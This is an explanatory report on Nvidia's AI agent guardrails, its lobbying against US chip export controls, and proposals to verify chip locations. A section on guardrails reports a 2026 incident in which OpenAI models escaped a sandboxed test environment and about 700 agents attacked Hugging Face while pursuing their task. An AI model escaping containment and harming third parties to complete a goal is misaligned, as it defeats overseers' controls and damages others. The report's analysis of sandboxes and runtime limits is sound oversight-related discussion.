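# Nvidia's AI safety guardrails and its opposition to outside regulation of AI

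## Nvidia's position in AI and the kinds of control at issue

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that developers use to train and run AI systems. On September 15, 2026, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco that AI needed no new laws or regulations, as Stanciuc reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026). Thirteen days later, Nvidia released the Open Agent Safety Platform, a set of tools for containing AI systems that act on their own. According to ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026), the release followed a series of security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and Nvidia cited recent incidents as a reason for it.

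The two positions are compatible, since a person can think that AI systems need tight limits and that engineers and customers should set them without help from legislators. But the product's effect on the debate over regulation is hard to predict. Legislators may decide that industry is handling the problem, or that a legal duty to contain AI systems has become reasonable because companies can now get the tools to comply. Whether Nvidia's safeguards replace government oversight or work alongside it therefore depends on both the tools and how governments respond to them.

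Huang has since left the company. Nvidia announced his resignation on November 12, 2026 and made its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. The board said it expected product plans to continue without interruption.

### What Nvidia sells

Most of Nvidia's income comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia first made them to draw images for video games. Neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, need enormous amounts of similar arithmetic, and GPUs became the standard equipment for it. People in the industry call a chip for this purpose an AI accelerator.

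Besides GPUs, Nvidia sells much of the other computing equipment in a data center. This includes CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run a server's operating system and hand work to the GPUs, and the cables and switches that join thousands of GPUs into one machine. Nvidia also sells data processing units (DPUs), which handle a server's network traffic and can inspect or block it independently of the main processor. This matters for safety because an intruder who takes over the main processor does not automatically control the DPU. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 GPUs and their CPUs into a single rack.

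In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centers. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how much AI computing power exists and who holds it, estimates that computing products made up 80 to 85 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in recent years, and networking the rest. Computing also includes software and rented cloud computing, but these brought in only about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024, and safety software accounts for only a fraction of that $2 billion. If Nvidia's safeguards pay for themselves, they most likely do so indirectly, by making customers comfortable enough to run more AI on more chips.

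The software is nonetheless extensive. *Nvidia built the AI factory* (Kerravala, 2026) lists BlueField DPUs, Morpheus cybersecurity software and NeMo Guardrails software for chatbots among products that Nvidia had offered for years, and notes that security firms such as Palo Alto and Fortinet run their own products on Nvidia's. Nvidia also publishes a family of language models called Nemotron, so it develops AI as well as supplying other developers. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share and download AI models, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's filing.

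### Market share and reach

*英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, put Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market at about 90 percent in August 2026. Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power is lower, at a little over 60 percent, because that count includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and use in many of their data centers. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, and that it led because of its own chips, the TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. In China, domestic suppliers had passed half the market by July, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models, Li reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*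 (2026).

Most developers use Nvidia's chips through a cloud company. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI as renting from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave and working mostly on Nvidia chips. Anthropic divides its work among Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and Trainium plausibly made up more than half of its fleet in late 2025. A safeguard that existed only in Nvidia's hardware would have covered nearly all of OpenAI's work at that time and perhaps less than half of Anthropic's.

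Nvidia also supplies many organizations besides the best-known AI laboratories. Epoch AI measures computing power in units of one H100, an Nvidia GPU released in 2022. It estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million of these units at the end of 2025, by which time Nvidia had sold more than 13 million. About seven-eighths of the computing power Nvidia had sold therefore went to other developers, banks, hospitals, governments, and the cloud companies' own services. A default setting in Nvidia's software can reach thousands of firms, whereas legislators who write rules for "frontier developers" have only a handful in mind.

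Nvidia is an infrastructure provider, a company that supplies the chips, servers, cloud or base software on which others build and run AI. When it improves a safety function, every customer who installs the new version gets the improvement, and no one has to persuade developers one by one. Flaws in its software can spread the same way. In 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which lets programs running in isolated compartments, or containers, use a GPU. The flaw allowed a program to break out of its container. Kerravala points out that a flaw in code beneath nearly every AI workload is a risk to the whole industry. Nvidia's influence is limited, though, because a cloud company that has bought its servers decides which of the optional safety functions to turn on.

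### Guardrails, agents, sandboxes and runtimes

A guardrail is a technical limit that blocks, filters or constrains what an AI system takes in, says or does. Early guardrails dealt mostly with chatbots, and so with words. Newer ones deal with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, running code and acting on other computer systems. For example, a system that looks up a customer's order, pays the refund and emails the customer is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to get a refund is not.

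A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent needs other software to turn that text into actions, such as opening a file or calling up a website. The runtime is the software layer in which the agent runs. The agent's actions pass through it, which makes it a natural place for a guardrail. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that restricts what a program inside it can read, change or contact. Engineers often have the runtime start each agent inside a sandbox.

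Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort bills and wants patient records to leave its network only when they go to the insurer. The model's developer can train the model to refuse improper requests for records by rewarding refusals over thousands of examples, and the model will then usually refuse. But this tendency is spread across the model's billions of internal numbers, and no one can inspect them and say exactly when it will fail. A misleading instruction hidden in an invoice may be enough to make it fail. The hospital's technicians can also configure the runtime to open connections only to the billing database and the insurer. If the model then produces a command to send records to a stranger's address, the runtime will not open the connection, whatever led the model to produce the command.

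Only the runtime's limit is a guardrail in the sense above. It checks only addresses and permissions, so if the agent sends the wrong patient's file to the insurer, the file goes through because the connection is permitted. A well-trained model might have caught the mistake. The usual engineering argument for using both training and guardrails is that they fail in different circumstances.

Guardrails also fail to do what they were built to do. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandboxed test environment and reached the open internet. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face as they tried to complete their test, according to an investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research that ABC News cited. A sandbox blocks only the escape routes its builders thought of, and a capable agent trying to finish a task may find one they missed.

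### Three kinds of regulation

Nvidia has objected to government rules of quite different types, and "opposition to regulation" blurs them together.

Export controls are government rules on which chips a company may sell to which countries and customers. They bind Nvidia directly and take effect before anyone trains a model on the chips. The money at stake is large. Nvidia forecasts $130 billion in revenue for the quarter after October 2026, assuming no sales of data center computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer.

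A government can also require certain functions in the chips themselves. These could include location verification, a technical or administrative check that a chip is where its owner says it is, or a way to disable a chip remotely. Such requirements govern the chip's design and continue to matter for years after the sale.

Safety duties on those who build or deploy AI fall mainly on Nvidia's customers. Such duties might require a developer to test a model before release, report accidents or keep a way of stopping the system. One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress. According to 鲍's *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to restrict, pause or shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a system showed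 signs of a loss of control that could cause catastrophic harm. Nvidia could face such duties itself if its Nemotron models were advanced enough, but its greater exposure is probably indirect, since rules that slow its customers may also slow their chip purchases.

Nvidia's guardrails are much more relevant to some of these rules than to others. A guardrail cannot replace an export control, because the export control restricts who can get the chips, and a buyer the US government distrusts could leave the guardrail off. Required chip functions are much closer to what Nvidia already makes. A DPU that cuts off an agent's traffic and a chip that can be disabled remotely are both hardware controls, and the dispute is largely over who could use them. Guardrails could most plausibly replace legal safety duties. A law requiring containment has the same aim as a product that provides it, so a company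 selling the product can argue with some force that the law is unnecessary.

### Substitute or complement

A guardrail substitutes for oversight when it takes the place of a rule. It complements oversight when a rule relies on it or when it covers what the rule leaves out. The same product can do either. For example, a runtime might have a function that halts every agent in a data center at once. It would complement the AI Kill Switch Act if Congress passed the bill and developers installed the runtime to comply, but it would substitute for the law if Congress dropped the bill after hearing that such runtimes were already on sale. Technical quality alone therefore cannot show which role a guardrail plays, and four further questions help.

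A runtime enforces whatever policy someone has written for it. In the hospital's case, the technicians wrote the policy with the hospital's interests in mind. A regulator could instead set a minimum that every hospital's policy must meet. The supplier also influences the policy, because many customers never change a product's default settings.

The hospital may check its own logs, or it may pay for an external audit, which is an examination of a company's safety practice by a body the company does not control. A government inspector might have a right to see the logs whether or not the hospital agrees. A guardrail that produces good records makes all of these checks easier, so a product can help oversight a great deal even if no one intended it to.

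Engineers tend to worry that an AI agent will disable its own restraints, while lawyers tend to worry that the people using it will. Enforcing a limit on a separate processor is a strong answer to the first concern, but it does not prevent a hospital's managers from disabling the limit because it slows billing. In a statement quoted by ABC News, Nvidia describes its platform as a set of "open, customizable tools", and customers can usually loosen whatever they can customize. Only a law, a contract or an insurer's conditions would stop them.

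After a product fails, the supplier issues a correction and may lose some business. Huang considers that kind of pressure sufficient, and 鲍 reports his view that market forces already discipline the safety of AI products. Market pressure works best where the buyer suffers the harm, but in the July incident OpenAI's test led to an attack on another company, Hugging Face. A legal rule can add penalties, compensation for third parties and a duty to report the failure so that others learn of it, but only if someone enforces the rule.

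The answers will often differ. A government may set a rule and leave each company to check its own compliance, or a company may invite outside auditors when no law requires them. Substitution is also hard to observe, because it consists partly in the absence of laws that legislatures would otherwise have passed. The best available evidence is usually what Nvidia told lawmakers while it had a safeguard to offer, and whether the rules that passed used such a safeguard.

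## Limits on selling AI chips to China

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia has argued against most of the restrictions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, publishes technical thresholds for chips. Companies must apply for a license to ship chips above those thresholds to listed countries. The bureau may weigh each application on its merits, which it calls case-by-case review, or apply a "presumption of denial," under which it refuses almost all applications. The bureau said in 2022 that it aimed to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons development, military planning and surveillance.

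### The first thresholds and Nvidia's redesigned chips

In October 2022 the bureau set two thresholds, and a chip needed a license for China only if it reached both. The first was a processing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of trillion operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly swap partial results.

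Nvidia's A100, its main data center chip at the time, met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800's score was still 4,992, but it needed no license because its connection speed was below the threshold. Nvidia later slowed the H100's connections in the same way to make the H800.

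The slower connections did not hold Chinese developers back much. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and V3 performed nearly as well as the leading American models of the time.

By then the bureau had already closed this route. In October 2023 it dropped the connection-speed test and began requiring a license based on the score alone, now called total processing performance, if it was at least 4,800. It also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimeters. Without it, a company could have split one powerful chip into several small ones that each scored below the threshold. A data center chip now also needed a license, or in some cases advance notice to the bureau, if it scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density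 of at least 3.2. The bureau extended the controls to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China.

Nvidia's objection in this period was commercial. Kress, the chief financial officer, warned in June 2023 that a lasting ban would permanently deprive American industry of the chance to compete in one of the world's largest markets. At the time, China and the other affected countries accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue.

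### How the H20 fit under the line

Nvidia's answer to the 2023 rule was the H20, and the arithmetic shows how closely its engineers worked to the thresholds.

The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 limit. Its silicon measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. For the H20, Nvidia kept the H100's basic design but disabled most of its capacity for arithmetic, leaving 296 trillion operations per second. The H20's score is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 points under the 2,400 line, and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. Its score was too low to meet the 2,400 condition and its density was too low to meet the 1,600 condition, so Nvidia could ship it to China without a license.

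By this score, a buyer needs almost seven H20s to match one H100. But the score measures only arithmetic performance. When a language model writes text, the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each new word or piece of a word, and its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. The H20 reads from memory faster than the H100 does, so it was good for running trained models even though it was poor for training large ones.

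| Chip | Total processing performance | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8.0 |

Nvidia did not break any rules with these designs. Under a numerical threshold, manufacturers know exactly what they may sell and can be expected to sell it. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, still saw the redesigns as evasion. In December 2023 she told chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut line to give China AI capability, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

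### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, got a quota of 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 points each. Small orders did not count against the quota, and large cloud companies could exceed it if they met security conditions. The administration wanted to stop chips from leaking to China through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centers in the United States and allied states.

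Nvidia attacked the rule the day it came out. In a statement, Ned Finkle, the company's vice president for government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. He argued that it would control technology already common in gaming computers, do nothing for American security, and push other countries to buy elsewhere.

The complaint about gaming computers was weak, since the quotas covered bulk purchases of data center chips. The complaint about other suppliers was stronger. A quota of 50,000 H100s was ample for most countries, but xAI, an American AI company, had installed 100,000 at a single site in 2024. A government with similar ambitions, such as the United Arab Emirates, would have had a reason to look for other suppliers.

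The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to begin complying. It is hard to tell how much Nvidia influenced the decision, because cloud companies and several foreign governments had also objected, and Trump was in the Persian Gulf that week to announce AI deals with states that the quotas would have limited.

### From the H20 to the H200

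The same administration had tightened the rules on China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, connection speed or a combination of the two. The processing score had not covered these speeds. Officials cited the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use.

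Huang campaigned publicly and privately against the decision. In May he called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. In July, after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses, and in August the administration said it would take 15 percent of the revenue. Then Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

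Congress was by then considering the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China or other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate put it into its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. The act used the same measure of processing performance as the existing rules. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide while addressing a problem that did not exist. Huang said it would harm the United States even more than the AI Diffusion Rule. Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill, which would have given them priority for chips.

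Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defense bill in December 2025. Nvidia had led the lobbying against it with the White House's backing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Within days, on December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100 in processing power and has faster memory. By the bureau's score, the H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20, which the same administration had stopped Nvidia from selling to China in April.

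The bureau's rule followed on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and read memory at less than 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, but Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, does not. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the rule came with a 25 percent tariff, third-party testing, checks on the buyers and a cap on volume, under which a company may send China at most half as much of a product as it sells to American customers.

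Nvidia helped write these terms. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) summarizes the transcript of a sworn interview that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave House investigators on December 2, 2026. Teter said that a senior Commerce Department official asked him to help work out the conditions under which Chinese companies could buy the chips. He sent a draft to prospective buyers and worked their edits into a proposal for Washington. Agencies commonly consult the companies they regulate, which know the product better than the agencies do, but here the seller and its customers helped write the conditions of sale. Teter also said he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s had ended up.

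### The bills of 2026

In both the H20 and H200 decisions, the administration loosened a restriction on its own authority after Nvidia had pressed it to. Members of both parties responded by trying to write the limits into law. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that three bipartisan bills were about to go into the Senate's version of the defense bill for fiscal 2027. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected that they would cause "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

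The AI Overwatch Act, led by Republican senator Jim Banks, is the bill that matters most to Nvidia. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, it would stop companies from selling chips in Blackwell's class to China and certain other countries for a minimum of 18 months. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a license, much as it can already block large arms sales. The bill also covers Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers. Current rules keep Blackwell chips out of China, so the bill would initially change little about what Nvidia may sell. But the president could no longer reverse the ban just by directing the Commerce Department to do so, and a case like that of the H200 would come before Congress.

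The Match Act would limit sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one, and would give their governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. Nvidia sells no such machines, and the bill would probably help it by slowing the Chinese factories that produce its competitors' chips. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, concerns tracking chips after export.

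All three sponsors chose the defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A measure inside it does not need its own majority on the floor, and opponents have to get it removed before the final vote.

### The lobbying campaign

Nvidia and its competitor AMD tried to do that again in 2026. According to Mills, Politico reported on September 29 that both companies were contacting the White House and senior Commerce Department officials more often. They wanted the administration to persuade lawmakers to strip or soften the AI Overwatch Act and to change the Chip Security Act. Huang was due to meet Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson at the White House that day to discuss AI. A week earlier, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, had asked Trump in a letter to confirm that Huang would take no part in the negotiations during a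 visit by China's president, Xi Jinping.

On December 1, 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that one effort to preserve the industry's sales to China cost nearly $10.5 million. Teter helped direct it through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member. The association represents many chip companies, so the sum is not Nvidia's spending alone, although the headline may suggest it is. People who knew of Teter's communications told CBS News that he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

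At a Senate hearing on December 3, Banks gave a different figure, telling Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act, Banks's bill from the year before. Nvidia reported spending about $640,000 on federal lobbying in all of 2024, so that figure, even if only roughly right, would mean a steep increase.

These amounts are small compared with what was at stake. Faisal reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from sales of less advanced chips in China, and the association's whole campaign cost less than half a percent of that. Access to officials probably mattered more than money. Teter could speak directly to the commerce secretary and Huang to the president, and the executive branch made both the H20 and H200 decisions. Congress was harder to persuade in 2026, when the same bills had support from both parties and Nvidia's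 opponents had a year's experience.

### Whether the controls help China's chipmakers

Nvidia mainly argues that a ban on American chips creates a protected market for Chinese ones. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, earns money it can spend on developing better chips. Chinese programmers write software for Huawei's system instead of Nvidia's and improve that system as they work. Eventually Huawei exports its chips and software to other countries, and the United States loses both sales and influence over how the world builds AI. Lutnick accepted a version of this argument in July 2025, when he said the government wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

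The market figures fit the argument. Mills cites a projection by the investment research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from roughly 40 percent in 2025 to around 8 percent by the end of 2026, while Huawei's rises to about 50 percent. Li reports that domestic suppliers already held more than half the market by July.

Whether the export controls caused the shift is less clear. The Chinese government had subsidized its chip industry for years before October 2022, and in 2025 it steered companies away from the H20 while Washington was willing to license it. Mills also notes that the industry ministry reportedly asked ByteDance and Alibaba in September 2026 to submit their plans to buy one of Nvidia's workstation chips. A government that supervises purchases this closely would probably limit its dependence on Nvidia under any American policy. If so, looser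 controls would recover less of the market than Nvidia suggests.

The security argument depends on how many chips China can make, so market share is also the wrong measure for it. A Chinese company can have half of its home market and still produce too few chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of that year Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s in total. Huawei has grown since then, as its market share implies, but controls on chipmaking machines still limit its factories.

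Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is the scarce input to advanced AI, because research papers and trained engineers cross borders easily, while leading chips come from a handful of factories and governments can count them. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Li's finding that Nvidia still dominated the training of China's most advanced models in 2026 also supports it. So does smuggling, since people take legal risks to import a product only if they cannot get a good enough one at home. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged the smuggling at the December hearing: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

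Both sides can cite DeepSeek's V3. Nvidia's supporters see it as an excellent model that a Chinese company built despite the controls. Their opponents point out that DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia had designed to get around the first version of those controls, and argue that the case therefore shows the consequences of setting a threshold that chipmakers can evade.

There is less evidence about military use. Huang said in July 2025 that China's armed forces would not build on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. In early 2024, journalists reviewing Chinese tender documents found that military institutes had bought A100s and other restricted chips, but in small batches. These purchases refute the claim that the Chinese military avoids Nvidia's products, but they do not show that it depends on them. An army that wanted large quantities would be unlikely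 to advertise for them in public tenders.

Nvidia's argument about influence also has a weakness. China's dependence on American chips would give the United States leverage only if Washington were prepared to withhold them, and Huang himself has said that Chinese buyers with the most at stake expect it to do so. Buyers who expect to be cut off have a strong reason to develop a second supplier while the chips are still arriving. Sales may delay a Chinese substitute, but they also give Chinese AI developers more compute in the meantime, and so far there is clearer evidence of the second effect. With AI improving as fast as it did in 2026, extra compute now may also matter more than a larger market for Nvidia some years from now.

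### Nvidia's change of position

In its announcement of November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it was confident that Congress, working with the administration, would set "appropriate limits," including on which chips companies may export to countries of concern and how many. Two months earlier, Nvidia had been asking the White House to have such limits removed from the defense bill.

Nvidia announced a reorganization at the same time. Its board had already created a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The company added the position of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board, and said it was considering outside candidates. It also created the position of vice president for global intelligence, who will lead a team with government experience, and had its chief security officer report directly to the chief executive. Nvidia said it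 would continue to visit customers' sites to confirm that its products were still there. It will also require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying a chip's location.

Nvidia was more specific about remote access. Export controls have traditionally applied to the physical chip, so a Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in another country without importing anything. At the Senate hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the banking committee, mentioned reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Commerce Department had recently issued rules on the practice. Nvidia said that it was applying them worldwide and that it supported legislation to give them a firm legal basis. The AI Overwatch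 Act has provisions on remote access, but Nvidia did not endorse that bill by name.

Huang presented the new position to Congress himself. Nvidia's board had rehired him as chief executive by the end of November, after he resigned on November 12. He answered questions from House members behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1 and appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully." He also said he had come to recognize that no company can stop smuggling alone. This admission is notable after his Dreamforce speech, although he was talking there about safety rules rather than chip sales.

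Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, which leaves open whether Nvidia looked hard enough for diversion. Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. US prosecutors are investigating the company over possible smuggling to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Huang testified that he had not believed it was diverting chips. Warren accused him of putting national security at risk for years to increase Nvidia's profits.

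Nvidia now also says it has always supported "first and best" access to its chips for American and allied customers, and Huang listed American priority among his principles. But Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made that priority a legal duty. According to Faisal, Banks asked at the hearing how Huang could now support a bill his company had lobbied against. The positions are consistent if Nvidia supports the priority as a business practice and objects only to the legal duty, which would let officials and competitors examine its order book. In that case, lawmakers can infer little from Nvidia's support for the principle about whether it would accept the legal duty.

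Nvidia also had less revenue to lose by conceding. China and the other restricted markets once supplied more than a fifth of its data center revenue. By the fall of 2026, $2.4 billion from China was about 2 percent of its total revenue, and it had stopped selling licensed H200s there and was telling investors to expect no revenue from the country. The bills were likely to pass whatever Nvidia said. According to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), lawmakers and advocates said that reports of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent made chip legislation more likely. Huang has testified that he did not believe the person was an agent.

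Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the chip measures needed, agreed to them on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing. The text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated December 8. The Business Times reported the next day that this final House version contained the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The bill would then go to Trump, whose administration had helped Nvidia defeat the GAIN AI Act a year before.

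## Proposals to track chips or switch them off remotely

Export controls take effect when a chip is sold, but smugglers usually act after that. A company in Malaysia can buy Nvidia servers legally and later ship them to China without Nvidia or the Commerce Department finding out. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills in the defense package, want exporters to be able to check where their chips are. Nvidia's industry association opposed the bill, and Nvidia itself campaigned against a more drastic proposal, kill switches that could turn off a chip remotely.

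### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. License holders would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The bill would also have required the department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include making smuggled chips stop working, and to make any suitable method mandatory within two years of finishing the study.

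House sponsors soon dropped the study of modifying smuggled chips in a July 15 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), and extended the first deadline to a year. Under the redraft, nothing in the act directs the department to require a kill switch or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a permitted area). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

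Representative Bill Huizenga, the Republican who leads the bill in the House, offered it as an amendment to the defense bill in June. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), exporters would need a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern." The amendment names three main ways to comply:

- Inspectors periodically visit the buyer's approved site and check or count the chips.
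- An American company, its subsidiary or another firm that the department considers reliable periodically attests that it can account for every chip. The American company must certify that it keeps secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal.
- The chip answers signals from a trusted server at a known place, and the server uses the delay to estimate how far away the chip is.

Attestation would suit a company like Microsoft, which runs its own data centers abroad and has a lot to lose by lying. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* praises the act for not prescribing a particular method.

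The same flexibility would let the department settle for a weak method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, notes that the inspections need only be "periodic." A smuggler who knows the date can prepare. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels could have approved that warehouse.

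Huizenga's June text was also looser than the committee's March text, which Rehman quotes. The March text required the final rule to include a duty to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it belonged, but under the June text the rule "may include" that duty. The June text also lets the Commerce Department waive requirements that would unduly burden American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Much would therefore depend on the department, where Nvidia has had more success than in Congress. The final defense bill has "taken language from" the act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), so its terms may differ from Huizenga's.

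The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bureau would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. That many extra staff could not track millions of chips, so companies would have to do most of the checking. The estimate leaves out most of the companies' costs because budget law does not treat new conditions on an export license as a mandate.

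### How a chip can prove where it is

An internet address doesn't reliably show where a chip is because the user can easily disguise it. A satellite receiver would mean new hardware, which Huizenga's amendment says the act does not require, and satellite signals are weak inside a data center. Most proposals would instead use timing measurements to estimate a chip's location.

These proposals rely on a private key, a long secret number stored inside the chip. Nvidia's recent data center GPUs have one and can use it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that particular chip, but no one can produce the signature without the private key.

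To check a chip's location, a landmark (a server at a known place) sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server confirms the signature and notes how long the reply took. The number is new each time, so a smuggler cannot replay an old answer.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* the time for the round trip, the distance *d* between server and chip cannot exceed half of what the signal could have covered:

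*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

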